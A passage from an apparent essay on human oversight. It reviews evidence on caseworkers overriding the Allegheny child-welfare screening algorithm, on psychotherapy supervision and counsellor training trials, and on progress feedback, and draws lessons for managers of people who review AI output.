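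In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight, including Allegheny's. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green argues that none of these approaches is likely to work, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Like Sterz and colleagues, Green notes that the overseers are often the people the system was meant to outperform, and adds that checking a prediction is harder than making one. Explaining the output can increase people's trust in wrong advice.

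Green also objects that if people can't catch a system's errors, promising human oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and shifts blame for its failures onto its operators. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a mistaken facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work rather than the technology. Allegheny County answered worries about its tool by stressing that supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions".

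Research on bail supports the claim about competence. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90 percent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random.

The Allegheny screeners are a partial exception, and Green acknowledges in passing that they overrode many errors. But the fault corrupted data that screeners could look up for themselves. If the model instead gave too much weight to a family's past use of public services, for example, the records would look normal and a screener would have much less evidence of an error. The smaller racial gap in screeners' decisions suggests that they may offset some flaws of this kind too, but that is hard to confirm without a reliable measure of accuracy.

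The randomised trial by Grimon and Mills shows that people did better with the algorithm than without it, whereas Green doubts that people improve on the algorithm. Testing Green's doubt directly would have required a group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone, which was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the algorithm would have done alone, and concluded that workers with the score probably did better. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for giving workers the tool than for relying on them to correct it.

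The objection about legitimacy concerns what an agency knew when it made its promise, so good results can't fully answer it. Allegheny began using the tool in 2016. The study of the fault appeared in 2020, and was possible only because the fault had occurred and the county was open about it. Green would require an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before using the algorithm. Under that rule, the county would have had to test its screeners first, perhaps by having them judge old reports with deliberately altered scores.

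### What kept the screeners' judgment independent

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the screeners' working conditions, so they could only suggest why the screeners performed so well. One possible reason they give is that these screeners had learned to read the raw records before any score existed. The researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well.

That question has become more pressing. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use in September 2026, ten years after its launch. Screeners who joined the hotline since then have never done the job without it. The Rittenhouse evaluation came out in July 2026, but its data end in September 2019, so it provides little evidence about them.

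Some evidence suggests that reliance doesn't always grow. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a large western US county where a technical limitation let teams see a score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports, and this effect faded with time. But the afternoon meetings gave the county's staff regular practice without the score, which Allegheny's screeners don't get.

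Access to other information probably mattered at least as much as experience. Allegheny's screeners had the caller's account, which the model lacked, and the original records, which exposed the effects of the fault. They also normally read both before running the tool. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm's advice when they had to make a preliminary decision first. This order may therefore have protected the screeners' judgment, although a busy screener could easily run the tool first and skim the records afterwards.

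There is least evidence about the supervisors. Screeners closed 34 percent of the reports flagged as mandatory investigations, and each closure needed a supervisor's approval, so supervisors were clearly willing to approve overrides. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't report how many requests supervisors refused. If supervisors refused many, they may have been catching bad overrides or discouraging good ones. If they refused almost none, the approval was mostly a formality. In Colorado, one Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a report "because of the score", so the prospect of a supervisor's review added to the pressure to agree with the score.

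Supervisors can also use the score directly to decide which cases need closer attention. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who received a risk score directed more services and foster-care placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The evaluation did not test whether supervisors could tell a good override of the score from a bad one.

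### When disagreement needs approval

Allegheny's rule makes closing a flagged report harder than any other disagreement with the score. A screener who wants to close one must persuade a supervisor, but doesn't have to explain going along with a mistaken flag. The notice also omits the score, so the screener can't see whether the family scored 18 or 20. Screeners hear about outcomes only after a death or near-death, so they learn about children whose cases they should have investigated, but never about families they investigated needlessly.

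All of this should make screeners less willing to object to a high score, and the results fit. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake: missed cases, in which screeners closed a report but a child went into foster care within six months, and needless investigations, after which no child did. Among high-risk reports, missed cases became less common after the tool arrived and needless investigations more common, as one would expect if screeners had simply become more willing to investigate. Among low- and medium-risk reports, where approval was rarely an issue, needless investigations fell while missed cases stayed about level, which looks more like a real improvement in judging which families to investigate.

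The extra investigations may well be worth it, because missing a child in serious danger is far worse than making an unnecessary visit, and some families benefit from an investigation that doesn't end in foster care. When the researchers instead counted an investigation as needless only if it confirmed none of the allegations, needless investigations fell at every level of risk. The default may also restrain prejudice. The racial gap narrowed most among high-risk reports, by 6.0 points, or about 65 percent, and that reduction lasted. The gap across all reports fell sharply at first and then partly returned.

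So the county may have good reason to want screeners to defer to high scores. But it also presents their discretion as a safeguard against the tool's mistakes, and the approval rule weakens that safeguard where the tool has the most influence. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that the racial gaps in individual screeners' decisions became more alike after the county introduced the tool. That is an improvement if the outliers were biased, but screeners who rely on the same score will also tend to make the same mistakes.

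Green lists supervisor approval among the mechanisms that researchers still need to evaluate, and the county could learn a good deal about it from its own files. It could compare reports just below and just above the cut-off to see how much the flag and the approval rule change decisions about families with nearly the same risk. It could count refused overrides to see whether supervisors exercise any independent judgment. It could also have supervisors review a random sample of flagged reports that screeners agreed to investigate, without letting the supervisors see the score.

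## Supervision of psychotherapists

Supervision of psychotherapists is closer to teaching than supervision in Allegheny, where supervisors approve or refuse individual decisions. A psychotherapist's supervisor discusses cases with the therapist but is usually absent when the therapist sees the patient. Many countries require this supervision as part of training. Researchers have tested it in randomised trials, some of which measured the effects on patients, so psychotherapy offers an unusual chance to find out whether these discussions improve people's work.

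### From the supervisor's office to the patient

In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which tries to change a patient's habits of thought and behaviour, supervision follows the format of the treatment. *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patients in cognitive-behavioral therapy* (Alfonsson, Spännargård and colleagues, 2017) lists agenda setting, problem solving, feedback and homework among the features of this supervision. Suppose a therapist is treating a man who has panic attacks and avoids buses. They have put off a planned bus ride together three times, and the therapist tells the supervisor that the patient isn't ready. The supervisor asks what happened in the last session and suggests a shorter ride. The supervisor may then play the patient while the therapist practises proposing it. The therapist agrees to try this with the patient before the next supervision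 meeting.

Alfonsson and colleagues describe the justification for supervision as a causal chain, in which supervision changes what the therapist does and that changes how the patient fares. In the bus example, the chain could break before the supervisor gives any advice, because the supervisor knows only what the therapist has reported. Perhaps it was the therapist who changed the subject whenever the man looked anxious. If the therapist hasn't noticed this, they can't mention it, and the supervisor will spend the hour on the patient's reluctance.

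The advice may also be poor. Alfonsson and colleagues find little empirical support for most of the recommended components of CBT supervision, and they think the research is too weak to support firm conclusions even about basics such as feedback. Even when the advice is good, the therapist may agree with it but not follow it, or follow it for a month and then slip back.

Even a real change in the therapist may do little for the patient. *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which patients' results were unrelated to the therapist's competence or to how closely the therapist followed the treatment manual. It also cites a smaller meta-analysis that found a weak correlation for competence and none for following the manual.

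Effects shrink as they pass along such a chain. If supervision raises competence by half a standard deviation, and competence has a correlation of 0.2 with patients' improvement, the expected gain for patients is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations. (This assumes that competence causes the improvement and that supervision works in no other way.) The number of patients needed in each group to detect a difference of size g, with the same error rates as in the colonoscopy calculation, is

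n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / g²

For g = 0.1, that comes to nearly 1,600 patients in each group, and more if many of them share a therapist. The studies that Schreyer and colleagues found had 2,282 patients altogether. Supervision could therefore have a small benefit for patients that none of these studies could detect.

### The pooled trials

Schreyer and colleagues screened about 15,000 titles and found 32 studies that measured outcomes before and after a period of supervision. Twenty-one had a comparison group, and 16 of those were randomised. Thirteen had figures that could be pooled statistically in a meta-analysis for at least one of three outcomes: the therapist's competence, the patient's symptoms, and the alliance (the working relationship between therapist and patient).

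Because the studies used different scales, Schreyer and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' g:

g = (mean with supervision − mean in the comparison group) / standard deviation × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

N is the number of people in the study. The last term corrects for the upward bias in small studies, and reduces the result by about 2 percent when N is 40. In the table, a positive g favours supervision for competence and alliance, and a negative g favours it for symptoms.

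| Outcome | All comparisons (95% interval) | Against no supervision | Against another form of supervision | Without trials of one or two sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.47 (−0.14 to 1.07) | 0.95 (0.14 to 1.76) | 0.12 (−0.54 to 0.78) | 0.74 (0.20 to 1.29) |
| Alliance | 0.52 (−0.24 to 1.27) | 1.12 (0.21 to 2.03) | 0.05 (−0.76 to 0.85) | 0.92 (−0.03 to 1.87) |
| Patients' symptoms | −0.24 (−0.48 to 0.00) | −0.28, not significant | −0.11, not significant | No such trials |

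If competence scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.47 means that the average therapist in the supervised groups did better than about 68 percent of the comparison therapists. The interval for that figure runs from 44 percent, slightly worse than the comparison group, to 86 percent, a large benefit. The data are too sparse to tell whether supervision helped, though results like this are often reported as "no effect".

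The overall figure for competence also combines two kinds of comparison. In three of the seven comparisons, the other therapists had no supervision. The estimate for these is 0.95, which means the average supervised therapist did better than about 83 percent of the unsupervised ones. In the other four, both groups had supervision, often in versions that differed only in technology, such as live feedback versus a video watched later. Little difference would be expected between such similar versions, and the estimate is only 0.12. The estimate of 0.95 is more relevant to a manager deciding whether to introduce supervision at all, but it rests on three trials and its interval is very wide. The difference between the two estimates could also be due to chance (p = 0.097).

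When Schreyer and colleagues left out trials with fewer than three sessions, the effect on competence rose to 0.74 and became statistically significant. (Their discussion section reports this as the effect on the alliance, but their table shows that it was the effect on competence.) The four remaining trials also had consistent results, whereas an estimated 79 percent of the variation across all seven had been beyond what chance would explain. But two of the three excluded trials had compared one form of supervision with another, among university students, and those were the two with negative results. Leaving out the three trials therefore removed weak contrasts as well as short supervision, and four trials are too few to tell which explains the larger effect, so the analysis doesn't establish that supervision starts to work at the third session.

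The estimated effect on symptoms was a g of −0.24. If half of the comparison patients finished below a certain symptom score, about 59 percent of the patients whose therapists received the tested supervision would too. Those nine extra patients in a hundred would be well worth less than an hour of supervision a week. The estimate is more than twice the 0.1 that the chain calculation predicted. Supervision may help patients in ways that competence scales miss, such as through the therapeutic alliance, or the estimate may be too high.

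The poor quality of the studies makes the second possibility serious. Schreyer and colleagues rated three of the 16 randomised trials at low risk of bias, eleven as raising some concerns and two at high risk. They rated 13 of the 16 non-randomised studies at serious risk and three at critical risk. The most common problem was that researchers had not published a plan in advance, which leaves them free to measure several outcomes and emphasise the best. This does not prove that anyone did, and some trials received a worse rating only because the researchers did not describe how they randomised. There were too few studies to check whether disappointing results had gone unpublished. Schreyer and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, the lowest grade, for all three outcomes.

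### Depressed patients, a student clinic and psychiatric nurses

Results vary more between individual studies than the averages suggest. Bambling, King and colleagues (2006), in *Clinical supervision*, obtained one of the most favourable results. They randomly assigned patients with major depression to therapists with or without supervision. Some supervisors concentrated on skills for building the alliance, others on what was happening between therapist and patient. Patients of supervised therapists rated the alliance higher, and their depression improved more. The two styles of supervision worked about equally well.

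The supervised therapists had also met their supervisor once before treatment began, for a briefing on the alliance and on the patient they were about to see. The difference in alliance was already present at the first therapy session, so this briefing may have produced much of the benefit, and the trial can't separate its effect from that of the later meetings. Schreyer and colleagues add that adherence to the treatment manual was unrelated to patients' improvement in this trial, so the benefit probably didn't come from making therapists follow the manual more closely.

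Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016) examined whether clients' outcomes depend on who supervises their therapist. Supervisors accounted for less than 1 percent of the variance in outcomes. Whipple and colleagues (2020), in *Supervisor Variance in Psychotherapy Outcome in Routine Practice*, repeated the analysis with 3,030 clients, 80 therapists and 39 supervisors at a university counselling centre in the Rocky Mountains. Clients improved by an average of about 8 points on a standard questionnaire, and supervisors again accounted for less than 1 percent of the variance.

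If supervisors explain only 1 percent of the variance in client outcomes, the standard deviation between supervisors is 0.1 of the standard deviation between clients, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. A client whose therapist has a supervisor one standard deviation above the average would then be 0.2 standard deviations better off than a client whose therapist has a supervisor one standard deviation below it. That difference is close to the whole pooled effect on symptoms, but it is an upper limit, since the true share of variance may be much smaller.

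These studies can't show whether supervision helps patients, because every therapist in them had a supervisor, although they are sometimes cited as evidence that it doesn't. The variance between supervisors would be zero whether they were all equally helpful or all equally useless. The result does suggest that an organisation will gain little by searching for an exceptional supervisor, at least if it judges candidates by their credentials. Neither a supervisor's degree nor their experience made much difference in the original study.

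White and Winstanley (2011), in *Clinical Supervision for mental health professionals*, report a trial in a setting that looks more like an ordinary workplace. It took place in 17 mental health facilities in Queensland, Australia, none of which had supervision beforehand. Twenty-four nurses took a four-day residential course and then led supervision groups for 115 colleagues over a year. Each new supervisor also had their own supervisor, who visited at least monthly. In the comparison facilities, 71 nurses continued as before.

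The new supervisors came to think more highly of supervision, and their colleagues reported more trust and rapport. But patients' satisfaction hardly changed, with a median score of 65 at both the start and the end. Staff ratings of the quality of care did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.088). Only one facility, a small private one, clearly improved on both measures. White and Winstanley point to its enthusiastic managers, its committed supervisor and the fact that every nurse took part. These are reasonable guesses, but one of nine facilities will always do best, and anyone who looks afterwards for what set it apart will find something.

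Elsewhere the main obstacle was the duty roster, because whoever drew it up decided in practice whether nurses could attend. Some managers were openly hostile. White and Winstanley conclude that good supervisors achieved little where the surrounding culture was bad. If so, the trial tested the introduction of supervision into busy hospitals as much as supervision itself.

The trial is also a weak test of supervision. Some senior managers refused to take part unless their units received supervision, many participants dropped out, and the patient results that White and Winstanley report measure satisfaction rather than recovery. The trial was registered in July 2011, two and a half years after data collection ended (ANZCTR, *The implementation and evaluation of Clinical Supervision in mental health settings*, 2011). White and Winstanley's own company licenses the questionnaire on which nurses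 rated their supervision. Given these problems, the lack of an overall benefit is weak evidence of what supervision can do, but it does show how easily a programme that its participants value can have no visible effect on patient results.

### Hearing the session instead of hearing about it

A supervisor who wants to know what the therapist really did can listen to a recording or watch live. In bug-in-the-eye supervision, a live method, the supervisor follows the session from elsewhere and types comments on a screen only the therapist can see. In the bus example, the supervisor could write "stay with the bus" as the therapist began to change the subject.

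Direct observation seems far better than relying on the therapist's account, and professional bodies have acted on that assumption. *Content of the Best Practices in Clinical Supervision* recommends that feedback rest at least partly on direct observation. The main US accrediting body for counsellor training has required audio or video recordings in trainees' supervision since at least 2009, according to *An empirical method for spot checking supervision videotapes*.

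The trials give this only modest support. Schreyer and colleagues cite two reviews of live supervision, which found it better than no supervision and about as good as other kinds. In one study, therapists supervised live by teleconference scored significantly higher on competence than unsupervised therapists. Those whose supervisors used audiotapes scored only marginally higher than the unsupervised group, but the live and taped groups did not differ significantly. Another study found a marginal advantage for bug-in-the-eye over the usual supervision. Alfonsson and colleagues are more hopeful about video with feedback, which they think may improve competence and patients' outcomes, though they stress that few studies compare methods directly.

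Listening to recordings also takes up supervision time. Monson and colleagues compared ordinary consultation, consultation that included audio from sessions, and no consultation. Patients in the audio group did about as well as those whose therapists had no consultation. The researchers suspected that playing the recordings had left too little time to discuss cases. A supervisor with one hour can hear one session in full or discuss several patients, and the better choice may depend on how much the therapist's account leaves out.

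I would not conclude from this that self-report is good enough.

The interval for comparisons between forms of supervision runs from −0.54 to 0.78, so recordings could still have a useful advantage. Competence scores also measure the therapist's general standard, whereas the particular problem with self-report is that it omits whatever the therapist failed to notice. A supervisor who relies on self-report may teach well but still miss problems in the therapist's work.

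### Supervision that falls short or does harm

The trials mostly tested supervision that researchers had planned and paid for. In *Inadequate and Harmful Clinical Supervision*, Ellis, Berger and colleagues (2014) studied the supervision therapists ordinarily receive. They drew up ten criteria for minimally adequate supervision, used ratings from 34 experts to list inadequate and harmful behaviours, and surveyed 363 people receiving supervision. By these definitions, 93.0 percent were receiving inadequate supervision and 35.3 percent harmful supervision. More than half had experienced harmful supervision at some point.

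Inadequate supervision includes failing to monitor the therapist's work or to help the therapist improve. Supervision is harmful if it injures the therapist, psychologically or otherwise, or if the supervisor behaves in a way known to cause injury. Ellis and colleagues count all harmful supervision as inadequate, so the two percentages overlap.

The 93 percent failure rate may reflect the strictness of the standard as much as the quality of the supervisors. If supervisors had to meet all ten criteria to pass, and met each one 77 percent of the time independently of the others, only about 7 percent would pass. Most of those who failed would still meet most of the criteria. The figure for harm is harder to dismiss, but it also depends on the definition used. Cook and Ellis (2021) surveyed 310 people under supervision for a professional licence in the US and classed 30 percent as receiving harmful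 supervision. The share rose to 62.3 percent under a stricter rule that counted harmful behaviour even if it was rare. Both surveys also rely on reports from people who chose to answer, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for the whole profession.

Cook and Ellis found that people often failed to recognise inadequate or harmful supervision when they were receiving it, so satisfaction surveys will miss much of it. Inadequate supervision was less common where the therapist and supervisor had a written contract, perhaps because therapists with a contract know what to expect, or because conscientious supervisors are more likely to write one.

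Poor supervision may also distress the people who receive it. In the Queensland trial, nurses who gave their supervision low ratings became more likely to show signs of psychological distress over the year, while those who gave high ratings did not. White and Winstanley infer that only effective supervision protects well-being. Distress could also cause the low ratings, since an unhappy nurse may rate everything lower.

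### What a manager of AI reviewers can infer

The therapists in Schreyer and colleagues' review were 33 years old on average, and in the few studies that reported experience, they averaged just under five years. They had about nine supervision sessions over 13 weeks. Most were still learning the job, and the trials measured whether they learned it faster. A manager of AI reviewers worries instead that competent people will lose their skill over years of reading machine output, and these trials don't show that supervision prevents this. The therapists also treated patients throughout, which gave them practice that a reviewer of finished drafts lacks.

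The evidence is more relevant to new reviewers. It gives managers some reason to expect that regular supervision will build skill faster than none, but little reason to pay extra for a particular method or a well-known supervisor. Supervision in the trials averaged a little under 50 minutes a week, which is a sensible starting point if someone reserves the time on the roster. Relying on practice alone looks doubtful. FORRT's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2022 study that largely found no association between therapists' experience and their patients' outcomes.

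A manager can also avoid some of the weaknesses of psychotherapy supervision with little effort. An AI system's logs already contain the output and the reviewer's verdict, so the supervisor can draw cases at random instead of discussing only those the reviewer brings. Checking a case takes much less time than listening to an hour of therapy. However, the argument for random selection is based on reasoning about the limits of self-report, not on a trial showing that reviewers supervised this way catch more faults.

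The effect of supervision should also be easier to measure in reviewers than in therapists. A therapist's competence affects a patient's recovery only through several uncertain steps, whereas catching more bad outputs is itself the result the organisation wants, and planted cases can measure it directly. The manager could choose at random which reviewers start supervision now and which start in six months, and compare the two groups' sensitivity (d') in the meantime.

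Trials of supervision for AI reviewers should randomise the reviewers, not the cases they discuss. In one of the trials that Schreyer and colleagues pooled, Andersson and colleagues randomised patients, so that each therapist discussed some of them in supervision and not others. The discussed patients did no better. Supervision may have been useless, or the therapists may have applied what they learned to all their patients, as a supervisor would hope.

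## Case consultation and feedback after training

Most of the therapists in the supervision trials were still learning their job. Employers of AI reviewers will more often send competent adults on a short course and then leave them to work on their own, so it matters how much of the skill they keep months later. Much of the best evidence comes from motivational interviewing, because researchers score this skill from recordings rather than relying on the practitioner's memory.

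Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling for people with mixed feelings about changing a habit such as drinking. The counsellor asks open questions, draws out the client's own reasons for change and avoids arguing. For example, if a client who wants to drink less says that the evenings are long, the counsellor might suggest that the drink has become a kind of company. This is a complex reflection, which adds meaning to what the client said. A counsellor who instead lists the dangers of alcohol is no longer following the method.

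### Scoring a conversation

In *A Randomized Trial of Methods to Help Clinicians Learn Motivational Interviewing* (2004), Miller, Yahne and colleagues had scorers listen to the same 20 minutes of a session three times. On the first pass, the scorers rated general qualities, including the counsellor's overall grasp of the method (its "spirit") from 1 to 7. On the second, they categorised every remark by the counsellor and client. On the third, they timed how long each person talked.

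Scorers can also drift from the standard. To prevent this, a second scorer independently rescored a random fifth of the tapes, and the scorers did not know in advance which tapes would be checked. Miller and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between tapes. It was at least 0.97 for talking time and 0.95 for the ratio of reflections to questions, but only 0.65 for overall spirit and 0.51 for the share of reflections that were complex. The scorers agreed best on what they could count or time. However, talking time was also the measure least related to the others, so an organisation that chose its measures for reliability alone could end up measuring something unimportant very precisely.

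Rescoring would not have caught a drift that all the scorers shared, which is possible because one person trained and supervised them all.

### The months after the workshop

The trial randomly assigned 140 licensed addiction professionals to five groups. Four groups attended a two-day workshop. Afterward, one of them had no further help for eight months, one received written feedback on its tapes, one was offered up to six half-hour coaching calls, and one had both feedback and coaching. The fifth group studied a manual and videos at home while it waited for a later workshop. The table shows the average rating for spirit. A large clinical trial had set 5 as its standard of proficiency on this rating.

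| Training | Before | Day after workshop | 4 months | 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop only | 3.29 | 4.57 | 4.14 | 4.58 |
| Workshop and feedback | 3.82 | 5.00 | 5.13 | 5.13 |
| Workshop and coaching | 3.79 | 4.76 | 5.04 | 5.00 |
| Workshop, feedback and coaching | 3.65 | 5.04 | 5.44 | 5.00 |

At four months, the workshop-only group was level with the people who had studied at home (4.13), while the three groups with follow-up met the standard. But the workshop-only group had started lowest and still had about two thirds of its gain, so the table doesn't quite support Miller and colleagues' conclusion that the gains from a workshop alone had returned to baseline. At eight months, without any further help, the group's average was back where it had been the day after the workshop.

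Small numbers probably explain much of this movement, since only 14 of the 24 people in that group sent a usable tape at four months and 12 at eight. The ratings from the day after the workshop also came from interviews with actors, while the later ones came from sessions with clients. When Miller and colleagues tested all six of their measures together, the four workshop groups did not differ significantly at four months (p = 0.74). The home-study group's result also counts somewhat against feedback, because the group averaged only 4.18 at month eight, after it had attended its workshop and received written feedback.

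The researchers also asked participants to choose their best session to send, so the tapes show what participants could do when they tried and may not be representative of their usual sessions.

A larger body of evidence supports the trial's result. *Sustaining motivational interviewing* (Schwalbe, Oh and Zweben, 2014) pooled 21 studies with 987 practitioners and found that training raised skill by 0.76 standard deviations. Six months later, skill had fallen by 0.30 standard deviations in groups with no follow-up, about two fifths of the gain, but had stayed level (a change of 0.03) in groups that received feedback or coaching. Attempts to improve the workshop itself, such as splitting it into shorter parts, did not prevent the loss.

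Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that three or four contacts, totalling at least five hours over six months, were enough to sustain skill in the average study. This conclusion combines two separate comparisons, which may have involved different groups. Groups with three or four contacts held their level (0.01), and groups with at least five hours of contact improved (0.19). Where a study didn't give the length of a contact, the analysis assumed one hour, and three or four contacts of that length would not add up to five hours. Few of the studies assigned the amount of follow-up at random. A session about once a month is a sensible guess for a manager, but these comparisons did not directly test that schedule.

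Skill rose by 0.12 in groups where people missed few follow-up sessions and fell by 0.10 in groups where they missed many. Motivated people are probably more likely both to attend and to improve, so the sessions probably don't account for the whole difference. In an earlier pilot, Miller and a colleague trained probation officers whose supervisor had arranged the course, then offered them six free consultation sessions at their workplace. The median number attended was zero. The volunteers in the later trial completed an average of five of their six coaching calls.

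Volunteers may also need less follow-up. Beckman, Forsberg and colleagues (2017), in *The dissemination of motivational interviewing in Swedish county councils*, randomised 174 practitioners to a workshop alone or a workshop and six supervision sessions with feedback. Supervision raised skill further, but the workshop-only group largely kept what it had learned. Recruitment had been difficult, so those who took part may have been unusually motivated. Practitioners who keep what they learned may still not be proficient. According to Recovery Research Institute's *How Effective are Motivational Interview (MI) Trainings for Addiction?*, participants reached even beginning proficiency in only two of twelve studies, and both continued supervision well past the initial training.

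### Hours of consultation

Beidas and colleagues (2012), in *Training and Consultation to Promote Implementation of an Empirically Supported Treatment*, studied a different skill, cognitive behavioural therapy for anxious children. They randomly assigned 115 community therapists to one of three six-hour courses: a conventional workshop, a computer version of it, or a workshop built around role-play and discussion. Every therapist could then join a weekly group consultation by telephone or internet for three months. Before the course, after it, and again at three months, each therapist was recorded preparing an anxious child, played by an actor, for a session. Scorers who didn't know which course the therapist had taken rated the recordings.

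The type of course made little difference. Across all three, adherence (how many of six required techniques the therapist used) rose from 1.6 to 3.0, and skill rose from 2.9 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale. The role-play course improved skill slightly more than the computer course. After the course, about 38 percent of therapists met the researchers' standard for adherence and 65 percent met the standard for skill. Three months later, after an average of seven hours of consultation, 61 percent met the standard for adherence and 85 percent met the standard for skill.

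Therapists who had attended more hours scored higher at three months. Beidas and colleagues put the benefit of each hour at 0.4 points of adherence and 0.3 points of skill, which is almost certainly too much. At that rate, seven hours would lift the average therapist from 3.0 to nearly the maximum of 6. The figures match the standardised coefficients in their results (0.39 and 0.30), which are measured in standard deviations instead of points. The standard deviation was 3.2 hours for attendance and about 1.4 points for adherence, so the benefit per hour is nearer to

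0.39 × 1.4 / 3.2 = 0.17 points

Seven hours of consultation would then add a little over one point, which is still a good gain for the time spent. But the therapists chose how often to attend, and there was no comparison group without consultation, so part of that gain may reflect their enthusiasm or three months of practice.

The review *Effectiveness of training methods for delivery of evidence-based psychotherapies* rates the evidence that consultation adds to the effect of training as weak, and includes two studies in which consultation calls made no difference to adherence. Follow-up probably helps people keep a new skill, and it looks like a better use of money than a more elaborate course, but how much it helps is much less certain than the usual advice implies.

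### Experience without correction

Practice alone may not replace follow-up after training, even though a therapist who sees hundreds of patients has many chances to learn what works. In *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016) studied the records of 170 therapists and 6,591 patients at a US university counselling centre. Patients completed a questionnaire about their symptoms before each session. The average patient improved by 0.94 standard deviations, and this improvement shrank by 0.012 for each year that a therapist worked at the centre.

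That is a tiny decline, equal to about one fewer success per year among 148 patients, and about 39 percent of the therapists improved over time. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, the therapist's caseload and the therapist's experience at the start. Experience did seem to help therapists keep patients past the second session. More important, therapists did not improve on average, and there was no improvement in the 2022 replication mentioned earlier either. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, 29 therapists did standardised role-plays, and those with more years of experience scored, if anything, somewhat lower (r = −0.33, p = 0.077).

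Therapists, however, rate their own work highly. Walfish, McAlister and colleagues (2012), in *An Investigation of Self-Assessment Bias in Mental Health Providers*, asked 129 clinicians in private practice to compare their skills with those of colleagues who had similar credentials. On average, they placed themselves at the 80th percentile. A quarter chose the 90th or higher, and nobody chose a figure below the 50th. Only 26 percent of those invited replied, so it is possible, though unlikely, that none of the weaker clinicians took part. But the respondents also estimated that 77 percent of their clients improved and under 4 percent got worse. Walfish and colleagues compare these estimates with a sample of about 6,000 patients in routine care, of whom a third improved and 8 percent got worse.

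A 2005 study by Hannan and colleagues, which the same paper describes, comes closer to testing calibration because it compared therapists' predictions with the same patients' outcomes. The therapists expected 91 percent of the patients to do well, and about 40 percent did. They had identified one of the 40 patients who ended treatment worse than they began it. In signal detection terms, they could have missed the others because of low sensitivity or a very high threshold for predicting failure. Their general optimism suggests that the threshold was at least part of the problem. They may have seen signs of trouble in many of these patients but not considered them strong enough to predict failure.

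Miller and colleagues borrow a comparison from the psychologist Jay Ziskin, who likened clinical practice to learning golf in dense fog, where the player feels the club hit the ball but never sees where it lands. A patient who is getting worse may stop coming. Another may recover, perhaps because of the therapy and perhaps because they found a job. These results come too late, and have too many possible causes, to show the therapist which remark was a mistake. People who review AI drafts get even less feedback, because they usually never see an error again once they have approved it.

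Training alone doesn't give people an accurate view of their own skill. In Miller and colleagues' trial, practitioners' belief in their own proficiency correlated only 0.21 with their rating for spirit, and those who thought themselves good listeners made a slightly smaller share of complex reflections. After the earlier pilot workshop, participants believed they had mastered the method and reported less interest in further training, but their tapes showed only modest gains. A course that leaves people believing they have mastered a skill may therefore make them less likely to accept the follow-up they need. For the later trial, the trainers told participants at the outset that the workshop would not make them proficient.

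### Telling therapists how their patients are doing

Progress feedback systems alert therapists when a patient is doing worse than expected. The patient fills in a short questionnaire at regular intervals, and software compares the answers with those of earlier patients. *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy* counts more than 40 randomised trials of such systems and reports an advantage over usual treatment of 0.14 to 0.15 standard deviations. With an effect of 0.15, about 56 percent of patients whose therapists receive feedback would do better than the average patient whose therapist does not.

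*Progress feedback in children and adolescents with internalizing and externalizing symptoms* lists estimated effects ranging from 0.07, which was not statistically significant, to 0.27 for all patients, and from 0.17 to 0.33 for patients who are not on track. It makes sense that alerts help most when there is a problem to report. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes*, a review of ten meta-analyses, finds a stronger effect on these patients when the system also gives therapists tools for working out what is wrong. Many of the underlying studies are weak, however. A trial protocol from January 2026, *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders*, cites samples too small to detect such modest effects and trials that judged success with the same questionnaire that produced the feedback.

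The therapists whom Goldberg and colleagues followed had this kind of score available throughout, and still did not improve. They could use the scores as they saw fit, so some may hardly have looked at them. The scores also didn't show them what they should have done differently. In a separate study of an agency with a clearer feedback system, Goldberg, Babins-Wagner and colleagues found signs that therapists can improve with experience.

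Another explanation is that progress feedback warns therapists about particular patients but teaches them little. The trials compare patients whose therapists receive alerts with patients whose therapists do not. A therapist who helps a deteriorating patient after an alert may be no better at noticing the next one unaided, just as detection software can raise the number of polyps found without improving the endoscopist's own skill. To test this, researchers would have to turn the alerts off after a year or two and ask therapists to predict which patients were deteriorating.

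Pooled data from six trials with 131 therapists suggest that progress feedback reduces the difference between better and worse therapists (*Progress feedback narrows the gap between more and less effective therapists*). *Transforming the Effectiveness and Equity of a Psychological Therapy* (2024) reports a similar change in a service that first reorganised its work and then gave practitioners individual feedback based on deliberate practice (repeated work on a specific weakness, with a coach and immediate correction). Because these changes came one after another, it is hard to say how much the feedback contributed.

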